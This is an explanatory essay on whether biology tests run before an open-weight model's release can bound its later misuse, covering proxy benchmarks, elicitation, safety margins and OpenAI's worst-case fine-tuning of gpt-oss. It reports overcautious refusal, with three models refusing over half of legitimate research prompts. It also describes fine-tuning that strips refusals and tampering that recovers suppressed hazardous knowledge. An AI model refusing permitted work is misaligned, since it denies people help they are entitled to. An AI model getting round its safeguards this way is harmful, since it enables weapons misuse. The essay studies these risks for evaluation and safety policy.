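# Can biology tests run before an open-weight AI model's release bound its later misuse?

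## Open-weight models and the biology tests run before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have released open-weight language models. Some of these developers first test whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon, and they cite the results as part of their case for release. After release, other people can connect the model to web search and other software, train it further, or use it to build new models. It is not settled how far the earlier test results apply to these later versions.

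### Weights, models and systems

A model's parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They hold whatever the model has learned, and they change only if somebody alters them or trains the model again. They are stored as a large file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the bigger of the two models the company released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB. It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB.

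A model by itself only turns text into more text. A product such as ChatGPT is a system that combines a model with hidden instructions, content filters, a search tool, user accounts and logs that staff can inspect. A company that keeps its weights private runs the whole system and can adjust any part. When a company publishes its weights, other people build the systems, which is why OpenAI called its document a "model card" rather than a "system card".

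Some developers publish safety tools alongside the weights. Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, with its Llama 3 family. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that the filter cut policy violations by an average of 65% across its benchmarks. But anyone who downloads Llama 3 can run it without Llama Guard. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but further training can remove those refusals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a warning about this with its jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

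Publication also ends the developer's control over who uses the model. A company with private weights can watch for suspicious use, close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer can still take down its own download page. The British government's AI Security Institute thinks this can slow the spread of a harmful model (*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*),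 but existing copies keep working.

Because the developer gives up control of an open-weight model, outside researchers can study and alter it without asking permission, and no single company decides who may use it. Casper and colleagues count both among the main arguments for openness. But the release can't be reversed, so the developer has one chance to judge the risk, using whatever evidence it can gather beforehand.

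### What the biology tests measure

Evaluators use biology proxy tests instead of having a volunteer build a weapon with the model. These tests are mostly harmless questions and tasks that require skills a weapons effort would also need. A release-time test is any proxy test that the developer completes before publishing the weights.

Multiple-choice knowledge tests are the cheapest kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) includes two well-known examples. WMDP covers security-relevant knowledge in biology, chemistry and computing, and LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 questions on research skills such as interpreting figures. Google explains the reasoning behind such tests in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The questions ask for information that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack, so a model that cannot answer them is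 less likely to enable severe harm. A poor score is therefore mildly reassuring, but a good score does little to show whether the model could enable such harm. The reasoning assumes that the information must come from the model itself, which is doubtful if the model can look things up.

Virology troubleshooting tests are meant to measure practical knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, some with images, describe laboratory work on viruses and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Much of the knowledge they test is tacit, meaning that people pick it up in the lab and seldom write it down. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

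In a related group of tests, the model has to find errors in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In ProtocolQA, the evaluator plants a serious mistake in a published protocol, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions from multiple choice to short answer, which is harder because the model can no longer recognise the right option on a list. Amazon used another open-ended test of this kind, BioLP-Bench, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

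A model may have read published protocols in training, so OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. It contains 52 protocols with three questions each.

Long-form tests come closer to the misuse people worry about. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, wrote a set of questions covering the stages of a biological attack from first idea to release. The model answers in free text, a second model grades the answer against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked that grader against a biosecurity expert. Safety-trained models tend to refuse these questions because they are openly about harm, though refusals are rare on most other proxy tests.

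In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to work through many steps. One recent example, ReproBAIT, requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for a version of OpenAI's current flagship without biological safeguards. Its scores ranged from 77.9% to 106.6% across the tasks, where a score above 100% is better than the published result.

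Human trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with other available resources. Meta ran one for Llama 3. Teams of two, with either low or moderate skill, had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Control teams had the internet, and the other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likely success. Meta's researchers found no significant difference and judged the release to be low risk. This trial comes closer than the other tests described here to measuring what a release decision depends on. However, Meta did not publish the number of teams or the size of the measured difference, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the trial might have missed.

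### Expert baselines

A raw score such as 45% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so evaluators give the same questions to human specialists. OpenAI and SecureBio have published the following baselines.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 108 | 19 scientists with doctorates: median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | not published | Experts with doctorates: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
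| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 experts with doctorates: 80th percentile 36.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting, earlier version | 350 | Human average 40% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 | Expert baseline 21.6% |

Whether a model outperforms humans depends on which human baseline the evaluator picks. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert on the tacit-knowledge questions, but none reached the experts' consensus score. A baseline also applies only to the questions it was measured on. The two virology tests in the table are versions of the same evaluation, yet their human scores differ by almost a factor of two.

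The human samples are also small, and specialists often answer only some of the questions. SecureBio reported in 2026 that an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored all but one of the experts on its hardest knowledge test, and that expert had answered only two questions. Newer models score far above some of these baselines. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scores about 61% on the VCT. But beating specialists on a written test is not the same as making a beginner competent in a laboratory, which is what release policies are about.

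### From a score to a release decision

OpenAI has applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to an open-weight model. Under the framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Whether the help is meaningful depends on what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A more severe level, "Critical", covers help for experts in developing something new and highly dangerous.

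The choice of 2021 means that a model can count as High even if rival models already offer the same help. OpenAI separately considers marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. A High rating is also not a prediction that a novice would succeed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

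No question set measures "meaningful help to novices" directly. OpenAI therefore sets an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the capability threshold. On TroubleshootingBench, this score is 36.4%, which is what the 80th-percentile expert scored. Staff report the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model is above or below the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The group weighs the scores together with other evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps the same definition and adds that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that a high score does not prove the model has reached it.

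A High rating does not prevent the release of a closed model. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Agent that rating in 2025 and deployed it with safeguards. The framework names three kinds of protection against malicious users: refusals that withstand attempts to bypass them, monitoring of use, and restricting access to trusted people. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its use or restrict access, and users can train the refusals away. The argument for releasing an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that it is not capable enough to be dangerous, and the biology tests are the main evidence for that claim.

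### Refusals and capability

Developers have not always tested for capability in this sense. A common safety measurement is the violation rate, which is how often a model complies with prompts that ask for forbidden content. Google measured this for its open-weight Gemma models, using synthetic hostile prompts and human raters, and Meta reported violation rates for Llama 3. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a key flaw in this practice is testing the model as released, since a determined attacker will use a modified one.

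The criticism is sound, but it is somewhat unfair to both companies as an account of what they did. *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also describe multiple-choice tests of biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, on which Google judged the models' knowledge to be low. Meta ran its human trial, but its account of the trial doesn't mention a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, so the teams may have met refusals that a real attacker would have trained away.

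A model's refusal rate on one biology benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology prompts to a range of models and found strict refusal rates from 0.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two others to 94.9% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. Some of these refusals were overcautious, since three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. *BioTIER* (2026), which separates hazardous prompts from benign ones, ranked the same Kimi model near the bottom of 52 models, in the same group as Llama 3.3 70B. The best open-weight model there, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 47.1%.

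SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra separates a model's knowledge from its refusals most clearly, because the testers had several variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. On one hazardous agent task, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the variant. On the VCT, SecureBio counted only the questions each variant answered, and the scores stayed between about 59% and 62%. The safeguards changed which requests the model would carry out but hardly affected its knowledge of virology. Refusals can therefore be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the zero to refusals.

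Capability tests are therefore designed to keep refusals from affecting the results. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the best supporting software available at the time, and to training it further if the company plans to release the weights. It did this for gpt-oss before release. The UK AI Security Institute also considers this worst-case testing crucial for open-weight releases, because an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers learns nothing about what modifying the model would do.

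Even a capability test of this kind covers one set of weights, in the settings its evaluators chose, before release. OpenAI built gpt-oss for use with web search, code execution and agent software, and advertised that users could customise it, so the systems people build around those weights will keep changing for as long as anyone has a copy. The question is whether a score measured on the fixed weights can set an upper limit on what those later systems will help someone do.

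## What it means for a test to bound later misuse

A lower bound is a level that a quantity cannot fall below, and an upper bound is a level it cannot exceed. Capability tests easily give lower bounds. If a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, it can answer at least those 45, and anyone who copies the tester's set-up should get much the same result. The 55 wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly with a better prompt, a search tool or more time to reason. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would like an upper bound, but a test only gives an estimate of the score to expect if people use the model with a particular set of additions and no others.

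### Notation for scores and additions

Let w be the released weights and a be everything someone adds to them, such as a search tool, agent software or further training. Further training changes the weights, but it counts as part of a because w always refers to the file the developer published. S(w, a) is the combination's score on a fixed test. Before release, the developer chooses some additions, a₀, and measures S(w, a₀). In the simplest tests, a₀ is just a prompt.

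After release, an actor with budget B at time t can choose from a set of additions, A(B, t). The budget includes computing power and skilled labour as well as money. The actor will want whatever works best, so the quantity of interest is

M(B, t) = the maximum of S(w, a) over every a in A(B, t).

M cannot fall as the set grows. Suppose the best available combination scores 52 and somebody then publishes a new search tool. M rises if the tool improves on that score and otherwise stays at 52, because the actor can leave the tool out. A larger budget also enlarges the set, as does the passage of time, provided that whatever people have published stays available. That is a safe assumption for software and weights that anyone can copy, but less so for a hosted search service, which its owner can shut down.

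S(w, a₀) is guaranteed to be a lower bound on M only if the actor could reproduce a₀. An AI company may have specialist data and engineers that a lone attacker lacks, so its test score can be higher than any the attacker could reach at the time. Developers who test a worst-case version of their model are trying to get such a score.

M also differs from the risk that a release adds, because an actor's additions could include a second, stronger model that accounts for most of the score. If M₀(B, t) is the best score the actor could reach without w, then M − M₀ is the marginal risk in test points. This difference can shrink while M rises, because other models keep improving.

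### The argument for a bound

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the simplest form of the argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The argument is that if the developer's own staff cannot get a model to do harm on proxy tasks, outsiders will not manage to do real harm with it. Shah and colleagues call this naive as it stands, since a bad actor may try much harder than the developer did.

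A more careful version starts from a danger threshold, T, and separates two ways in which the actor might beat the tester. Let e be the elicitation shortfall, the amount by which the actor could have beaten the tester's score on the day of release. Let g be the growth in M since that day. By definition,

M(B, t) = S(w, a₀) + e + g.

The weights stay below the threshold as long as e + g is less than T − S(w, a₀). A developer who treats a release-time score as a bound on later misuse is relying on four premises:

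1. The tester tried additions as strong as the actor's, so e is close to zero or negative.
2. Later additions will be small or slow to arrive, so g stays small for as long as it matters.
3. The score tracks misuse capability, so a system that scores below T cannot give the kind of help that T stands for.
4. The safety margin, T − S(w, a₀), is large enough to cover whatever remains of e and g.

The equation is true by definition, and the conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so the disagreement is about the premises. One objection to premise 3 is that a written test leaves out much of what a weapons effort involves, so either the score or the danger could change without the other. But even if the score measures danger perfectly, a release-time test can fail to bound later misuse, because the other premises are about what people will do with the weights.

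### How much elicitation is enough

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues want evaluators to find the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They acknowledge that there will always be some way to improve the score further, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation an evaluator should do. They consider having evaluators put in more effort than the threat actor would, after allowing for the quality of the work, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources.

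That judgement is more convincing for a company that keeps its weights private than for a developer about to publish them. Once it publishes, the developer can't withdraw its model after a bad result, so it gains more from overspending on the first test.

To outspend an actor, the tester has to know who the actor is. Zhang finds that developers often leave this implicit, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the actor before testing. Two of these, financial capacity and time horizon, correspond roughly to B and t. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides actors into four tiers, from ordinary users who do not modify weights to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

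Tse and colleagues point out that the tiers are not independent. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. In the notation above, A(B, t) for a small B comes to include things that other people made with a much larger B. A tester worried mainly about poorly funded attackers therefore can't test only what those attackers could build themselves.

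There is a natural cap on how much computing power a test needs to assume an attacker has. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which is about making safety training hard to remove, excludes adversaries who would use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into the original training. Such an adversary could train its own model without safeguards, so the released weights would add little. For a frontier model, though, the cap is very high, and a developer is unlikely to use a comparable amount on safety tests.

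Even with a fixed budget, there are too many combinations to test. Ten additions that a user can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, before counting the different settings for each. Casper and colleagues say that testing every modification would take too much compute. They add that researchers don't yet know which set-ups are necessary to test and which are redundant, so a tester can't safely pick a representative few.

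Outsiders need a way to tell whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks, recommends documenting the elicitation process and having the records independently reviewed, including transcripts of individual runs. It also counts training the model on the test task as useful evidence. But better training examples could have produced a better score, so the template recommends a more conservative threshold. The argument then depends less on how thorough the elicitation was and more on whether the safety margin is large enough.

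Most open-weight developers have not done enough testing for these refinements to matter. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile further training before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. For most releases, there is therefore little public evidence that the tester could match even what actors at the time of release could do.

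### Lower bounds and "tighter" upper bounds

Several groups advise people to read safety scores as lower bounds on risk. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, judge a model likely to be safe for open release if it shows no dangerous capabilities before safeguards are added and reliably refuses harmful requests afterwards. Even in this most favourable case, they warn that the tests give only a lower bound on risk, because evaluators cannot always bring out everything a model can do. The two statements are compatible as long as "likely" expresses a judgement about any capabilities the tests missed, not a measurement of them.

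David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, went further in evidence to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, which Zhang quotes. He said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right that they cannot prove safety, but low scores are still some evidence of it. A model that stays near chance after a serious attempt to improve it is more likely to be safe than one that scores just below the threshold.

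Tse and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that prompt-only tests give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, but say that tests on modified weights provide "tighter upper bounds". They cite an experiment by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

Che and colleagues tested eight methods of suppressing a small Llama 3 model's knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of change to the model's weights or internal activity. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. The version that best balanced suppressed knowledge with intact general ability scored 26%. The most effective prompt method raised that to only 28%, but the most effective modification raised it to 66%. An evaluator who had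 tried only prompts would have badly underestimated how much of the knowledge could be recovered.

This is a strong argument for testing modified weights. Still, 66% is another lower bound, because it is the highest score from six modifications and a seventh might have scored higher. A tester who tries more additions takes the maximum over a larger part of A(B, t), so the result moves closer to M from below. It can't exceed M unless the tester has something the actor lacks.

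The phrase "upper bound" has some basis in a narrower result. For the suppressed models, further training generally recovered more than the best prompts did. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using a model's score after further training as a conservative estimate of what unfamiliar prompts might achieve. They present this as an empirical pattern, and it concerns only new prompts, whereas an actor with the weights can also try new modifications. Even for prompts, a ceiling based on the best modification would have been four points too low for the original model in their experiment, which had nothing suppressed. The best modification reached 71% and the best prompt method reached 75%.

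The case for these tests rests partly on an analogy with engineering. Che and colleagues note that engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load, and they want AI evaluators to apply similarly excessive stress. But engineers can measure twice the expected load in standard units, and they have records of how similar structures behaved. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers measure the effort behind a modification in several ways, including computing power and the amount of training text, so there is no agreed sense in which a tester has applied twice an attacker's effort. An attacker with a better idea may also need less effort than the tester used.

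### Additions that arrive after the test

If the tester has matched every actor on the day of release, e is zero and the bound depends on g. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, argues that techniques for improving models after their main training make present results hard to interpret and future results hard to predict. These techniques include further training, as well as tools and agent software that don't change the weights.

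Shah and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity, in which two researchers raised performance on a benchmark by up to 20 times by letting a model use tools and reason step by step. A model that started from a very low score may still do poorly after such a gain. But the example shows that changing how people use a model can greatly improve its performance without changing its weights.

Forecasts of such gains are not yet reliable enough to base a release on. Eli and Joel studied post-training improvements as part of risk-assessment work at SaferAI, an AI risk-management organisation. Their write-up was meant to prepare for experiments, and they described it as incomplete and containing a lot of guesswork. But a developer who claims that later additions will be small needs such a forecast, and for open weights it has to cover an indefinite period.

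A developer could reply that the period is limited in practice, because an attacker has little reason to use the old model once better open models are available, so M − M₀ falls towards zero. This is a good reply for any single release, but it is weaker as a general policy because the developers who release those better models can make the same argument. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

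### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a measured score and the danger threshold. In the argument above, it has to cover what the tester missed and what comes later. It also has to cover sampling error. A score of 45% on a 108-question test, the length of OpenAI's short-answer ProtocolQA, has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so the model's score on a very large set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 54%.

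Companies mostly use margins for a different purpose, to leave time to prepare safeguards before their models become dangerous. According to Shah and colleagues, developers currently express the margin in months or in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. They then set the pass mark short of the threshold by that margin, so that the company still has time to prepare if a model fails.

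This doesn't carry over well to open weights. After publication there are few safeguards left to prepare, so extra time is of little use to the developer. The margin has to cover all the improvement that other people will get from those weights until the weights stop mattering, if they ever do. A margin in months is also hard to compare with a gap in test points, because the developer would need a forecast, which nobody has, of how many points a fixed set of weights gains per month as tools improve.

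Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess the "upper envelope" of what open weights make possible, and that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured score than a closed one. Their framework leaves how much lower to overall judgement, and also takes into account who could use the model and how well society could withstand the harm.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI review, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked at whether companies allow for later enhancements. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

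| Criterion | Results among the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| Explains how post-training enhancements affect capability assessments | 7 scored 10% or less; Anthropic and Microsoft were highest at 50% |
| Justifies that elicitation is comprehensive enough to match real threat actors | 5 scored 0%; OpenAI was highest at 90% |
| Tracks outside changes that affect risk, such as cheaper elicitation | 10 scored 10% or less; Google DeepMind was highest at 50% |

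Anthropic scored 50% on enhancements because it considers widely accessible ones when judging a model's capabilities. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check for progress in further training and tools. Meta scored 25% on outside changes for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

These grades describe written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The reviewers also scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. None of the 12 companies is Chinese, so the results do not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.AI, which publish some of the most capable open weights. The review suggests that most companies had not said whether they allow for later gains, or by how much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use risk tiers with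 built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Margins are also getting harder to establish as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned, in a passage Zhang quotes, that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

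### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets a danger threshold of 60 on a 100-question test. The model scores 45 as shipped, which leaves a safety margin of 15. The developer then tests three additions separately. Document search raises the score by 6 to 51, agent software by 5 to 50, and further training by 7 to 52. All three scores are below the threshold.

The combined gain from using all three depends on which questions each addition helps the model answer. If search and further training supply the same missing facts, they will help with many of the same questions, and their gains will overlap. If each addition helps with different questions, the gains add. The combined gain exceeds their sum if the model also gets some questions right only with all three, perhaps because it has to find a paper, understand it and then carry out a long calculation.

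| Additions in use | Gains overlap | Gains add | Gains reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Document search only | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Agent software only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Further training only | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All three | 55 | 63 | 72 |
| Margin below the threshold of 60 | 5 | −3 | −12 |

The overlap column assumes that the three additions correct the model's answers to 10 different questions in total. The last column assumes 9 extra questions that the model answers correctly only with all three additions. The developer's separate tests give identical results in every column, so they can't show which one applies. Testing the additions in pairs wouldn't show this either. If the gains add, the pairs score 56, 57 and 58, and the model passes every test until somebody uses all three additions together.

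Starting from a stronger version of the model also doesn't help much. Suppose the developer reports the score after further training, 52, and keeps the threshold at 60. The measurement now includes the gain of 7, but the margin has shrunk to 8. If the gains add, search and agent software still contribute 11 points, and the total is still 63. The stronger test usefully replaces one guess with a measurement, but the developer still has to guess how much search and agent software will add.

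Either pattern is plausible in real systems. Overlap is likely when two additions supply the same knowledge. Additions can also strengthen each other. A reader who commented on Eli and Joel's write-up argued that a language model able to query a specialised biology tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is much more powerful than either alone. This is an informed opinion, but no measurement supports it. A developer can find out which pattern holds by testing the full combination, but only with the search tools, agent software and training methods that exist at the time.

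## Further training by others: the gpt-oss worst-case test

Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested one such combination. Its researchers trained the model further, gave it a web browser and measured how well it did on biology tests. They call this "malicious fine-tuning". A more general term is worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model further to estimate what a hostile user could achieve with it. Wallace and colleagues describe the experiment, which is the most developed public attempt to test an open-weight model beyond the version that people download.

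A hostile user might train a model to undo its safety training, which uncovers abilities the model already has, or to make it better at harmful tasks, which could add new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these purposes separately. Wallace and colleagues tried both. They also point out that dangerous abilities can improve by accident when somebody trains a model for ordinary scientific work.

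### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled adversary who knows machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist examples and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, but could not build a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch. In terms of M(B, t), the best score an actor with budget B can reach by time t, the experiment sets B at a few million dollars and t at the release date.

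This adversary is much stronger than the novice in OpenAI's capability threshold. Assembling some of the training material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which Wallace and colleagues see as a reason to treat their results as an upper estimate of the help a novice could get. That is reasonable for a novice who has to do the training alone, but not for one who downloads a model that a skilled team has already trained.

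The line between further training and building a model from scratch is also not entirely clear. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the run would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An adversary near the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for the run itself. It would still lack the expertise, the training data and the money for all the experiments that come before a successful run, but a well-funded company might have all of these.

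### How OpenAI trained the model and what it compared

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. They produced two modified models for biology. The first no longer refused harmful requests. The second had also practised biology tasks with a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. Both started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. OpenAI has not released either model.

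A model that can browse the web may find some of a test's answers online. On ProtocolQA and the virology questions, OpenAI blocked websites that could give answers away. It also ran a classifier over the browsing records to look for cheating, and staff reviewed everything the classifier flagged.

The main closed model in the comparison was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from spring 2025. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to simulate an adversary who gets around a closed model's safeguards or splits a harmful request into harmless parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold for biology. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that the fine-tuned model was also below High.

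The competing open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The last two came out while OpenAI was still testing. The researchers also included Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing might add to an open model.

### Results

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts | Compared with open-weight rivals |
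|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Lower | Above the approximate expert baseline of 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point higher | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the consensus (80%) | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | Lower | Below the median (42%) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
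| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) | Clearly above all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | No combined baseline | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The largest change was on the long-form questions. The released model had refused them all, while the fine-tuned one scored above the expert baseline. The rival open models did about as well once OpenAI had bypassed their refusals, so the increase mostly reflects ability that the refusals had hidden.

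Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and having a browser. In a parallel experiment on cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had not been refusing and browsing seldom helped, the further training made little difference. The extra practice in biology therefore seems to have added fairly little by itself.

The fine-tuned model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues noticed this in early trials and gave it extra training in that skill, but it still fell short of the experts on both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. For the comparison with experts on TroubleshootingBench, models answered one question about each of its 52 protocols. With 52 questions, a score at the 36.4% threshold has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so a model would have to score well below the threshold for the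 result to be reassuring.

The baselines are uncertain too. OpenAI describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the consensus score of its 19 experts, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th-percentile expert's score. On the tacit-knowledge questions, o3 scored highest in the model card, but the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 in the paper. The two evaluations used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference is too small to mean much.

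Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. This majority voting did not improve scores on the tacit-knowledge questions. Voting corrects occasional errors, so the result suggests that the model's remaining errors were mostly consistent. A better way of choosing among the answers might still help, and they mention that using a second model as a judge could raise the scores.

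### Why SecureBio's tests ranked the model higher

The fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 on OpenAI's tests, but the two scored about the same on SecureBio's question sets. This is most likely because the two groups of tests measure different skills. Two of OpenAI's four tests involve finding mistakes in protocols, which is the task gpt-oss did worst. Three of SecureBio's four mainly test knowledge of particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, and specialised facts that only a few experts know. The fine-tuned model was good at written questions of this kind, and it could look things up.

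SecureBio's fourth test was the Virology Capabilities Test. Gpt-oss cannot process images, so every model answered only the 101 questions that do not need them. This made the comparison of reasoning fairer, but it also removed an advantage o3 would have in a real laboratory, where a user might show the model a photograph of a failed experiment.

Chance may also have contributed. A score near 50% on 101 questions has a standard error of about five points, as large as the lead over DeepSeek R1-0528. An average over four tests varies less by chance than a single test, but a gap of 3 to 5 points is still modest.

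Besides these question sets, SecureBio's assessment included longer design tasks, agent tasks and manual probing by specialists. OpenAI reports that, across all of this, SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", which agrees with OpenAI's ranking.

The ranking matters because OpenAI used o3 as a marker for the High threshold. If the fine-tuned model is level with o3 rather than clearly weaker, its safety margin is no larger than o3's, which may have been small.

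### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They read an early draft of the paper, which described a trial of the method on o4-mini, a smaller closed model. They also saw details of the training material and met with the researchers. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and METR did not assess it.

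METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference may come from an urgent request for clear criteria, which METR considered partly addressed and did not count in the table. Across all reviewers, OpenAI reported acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

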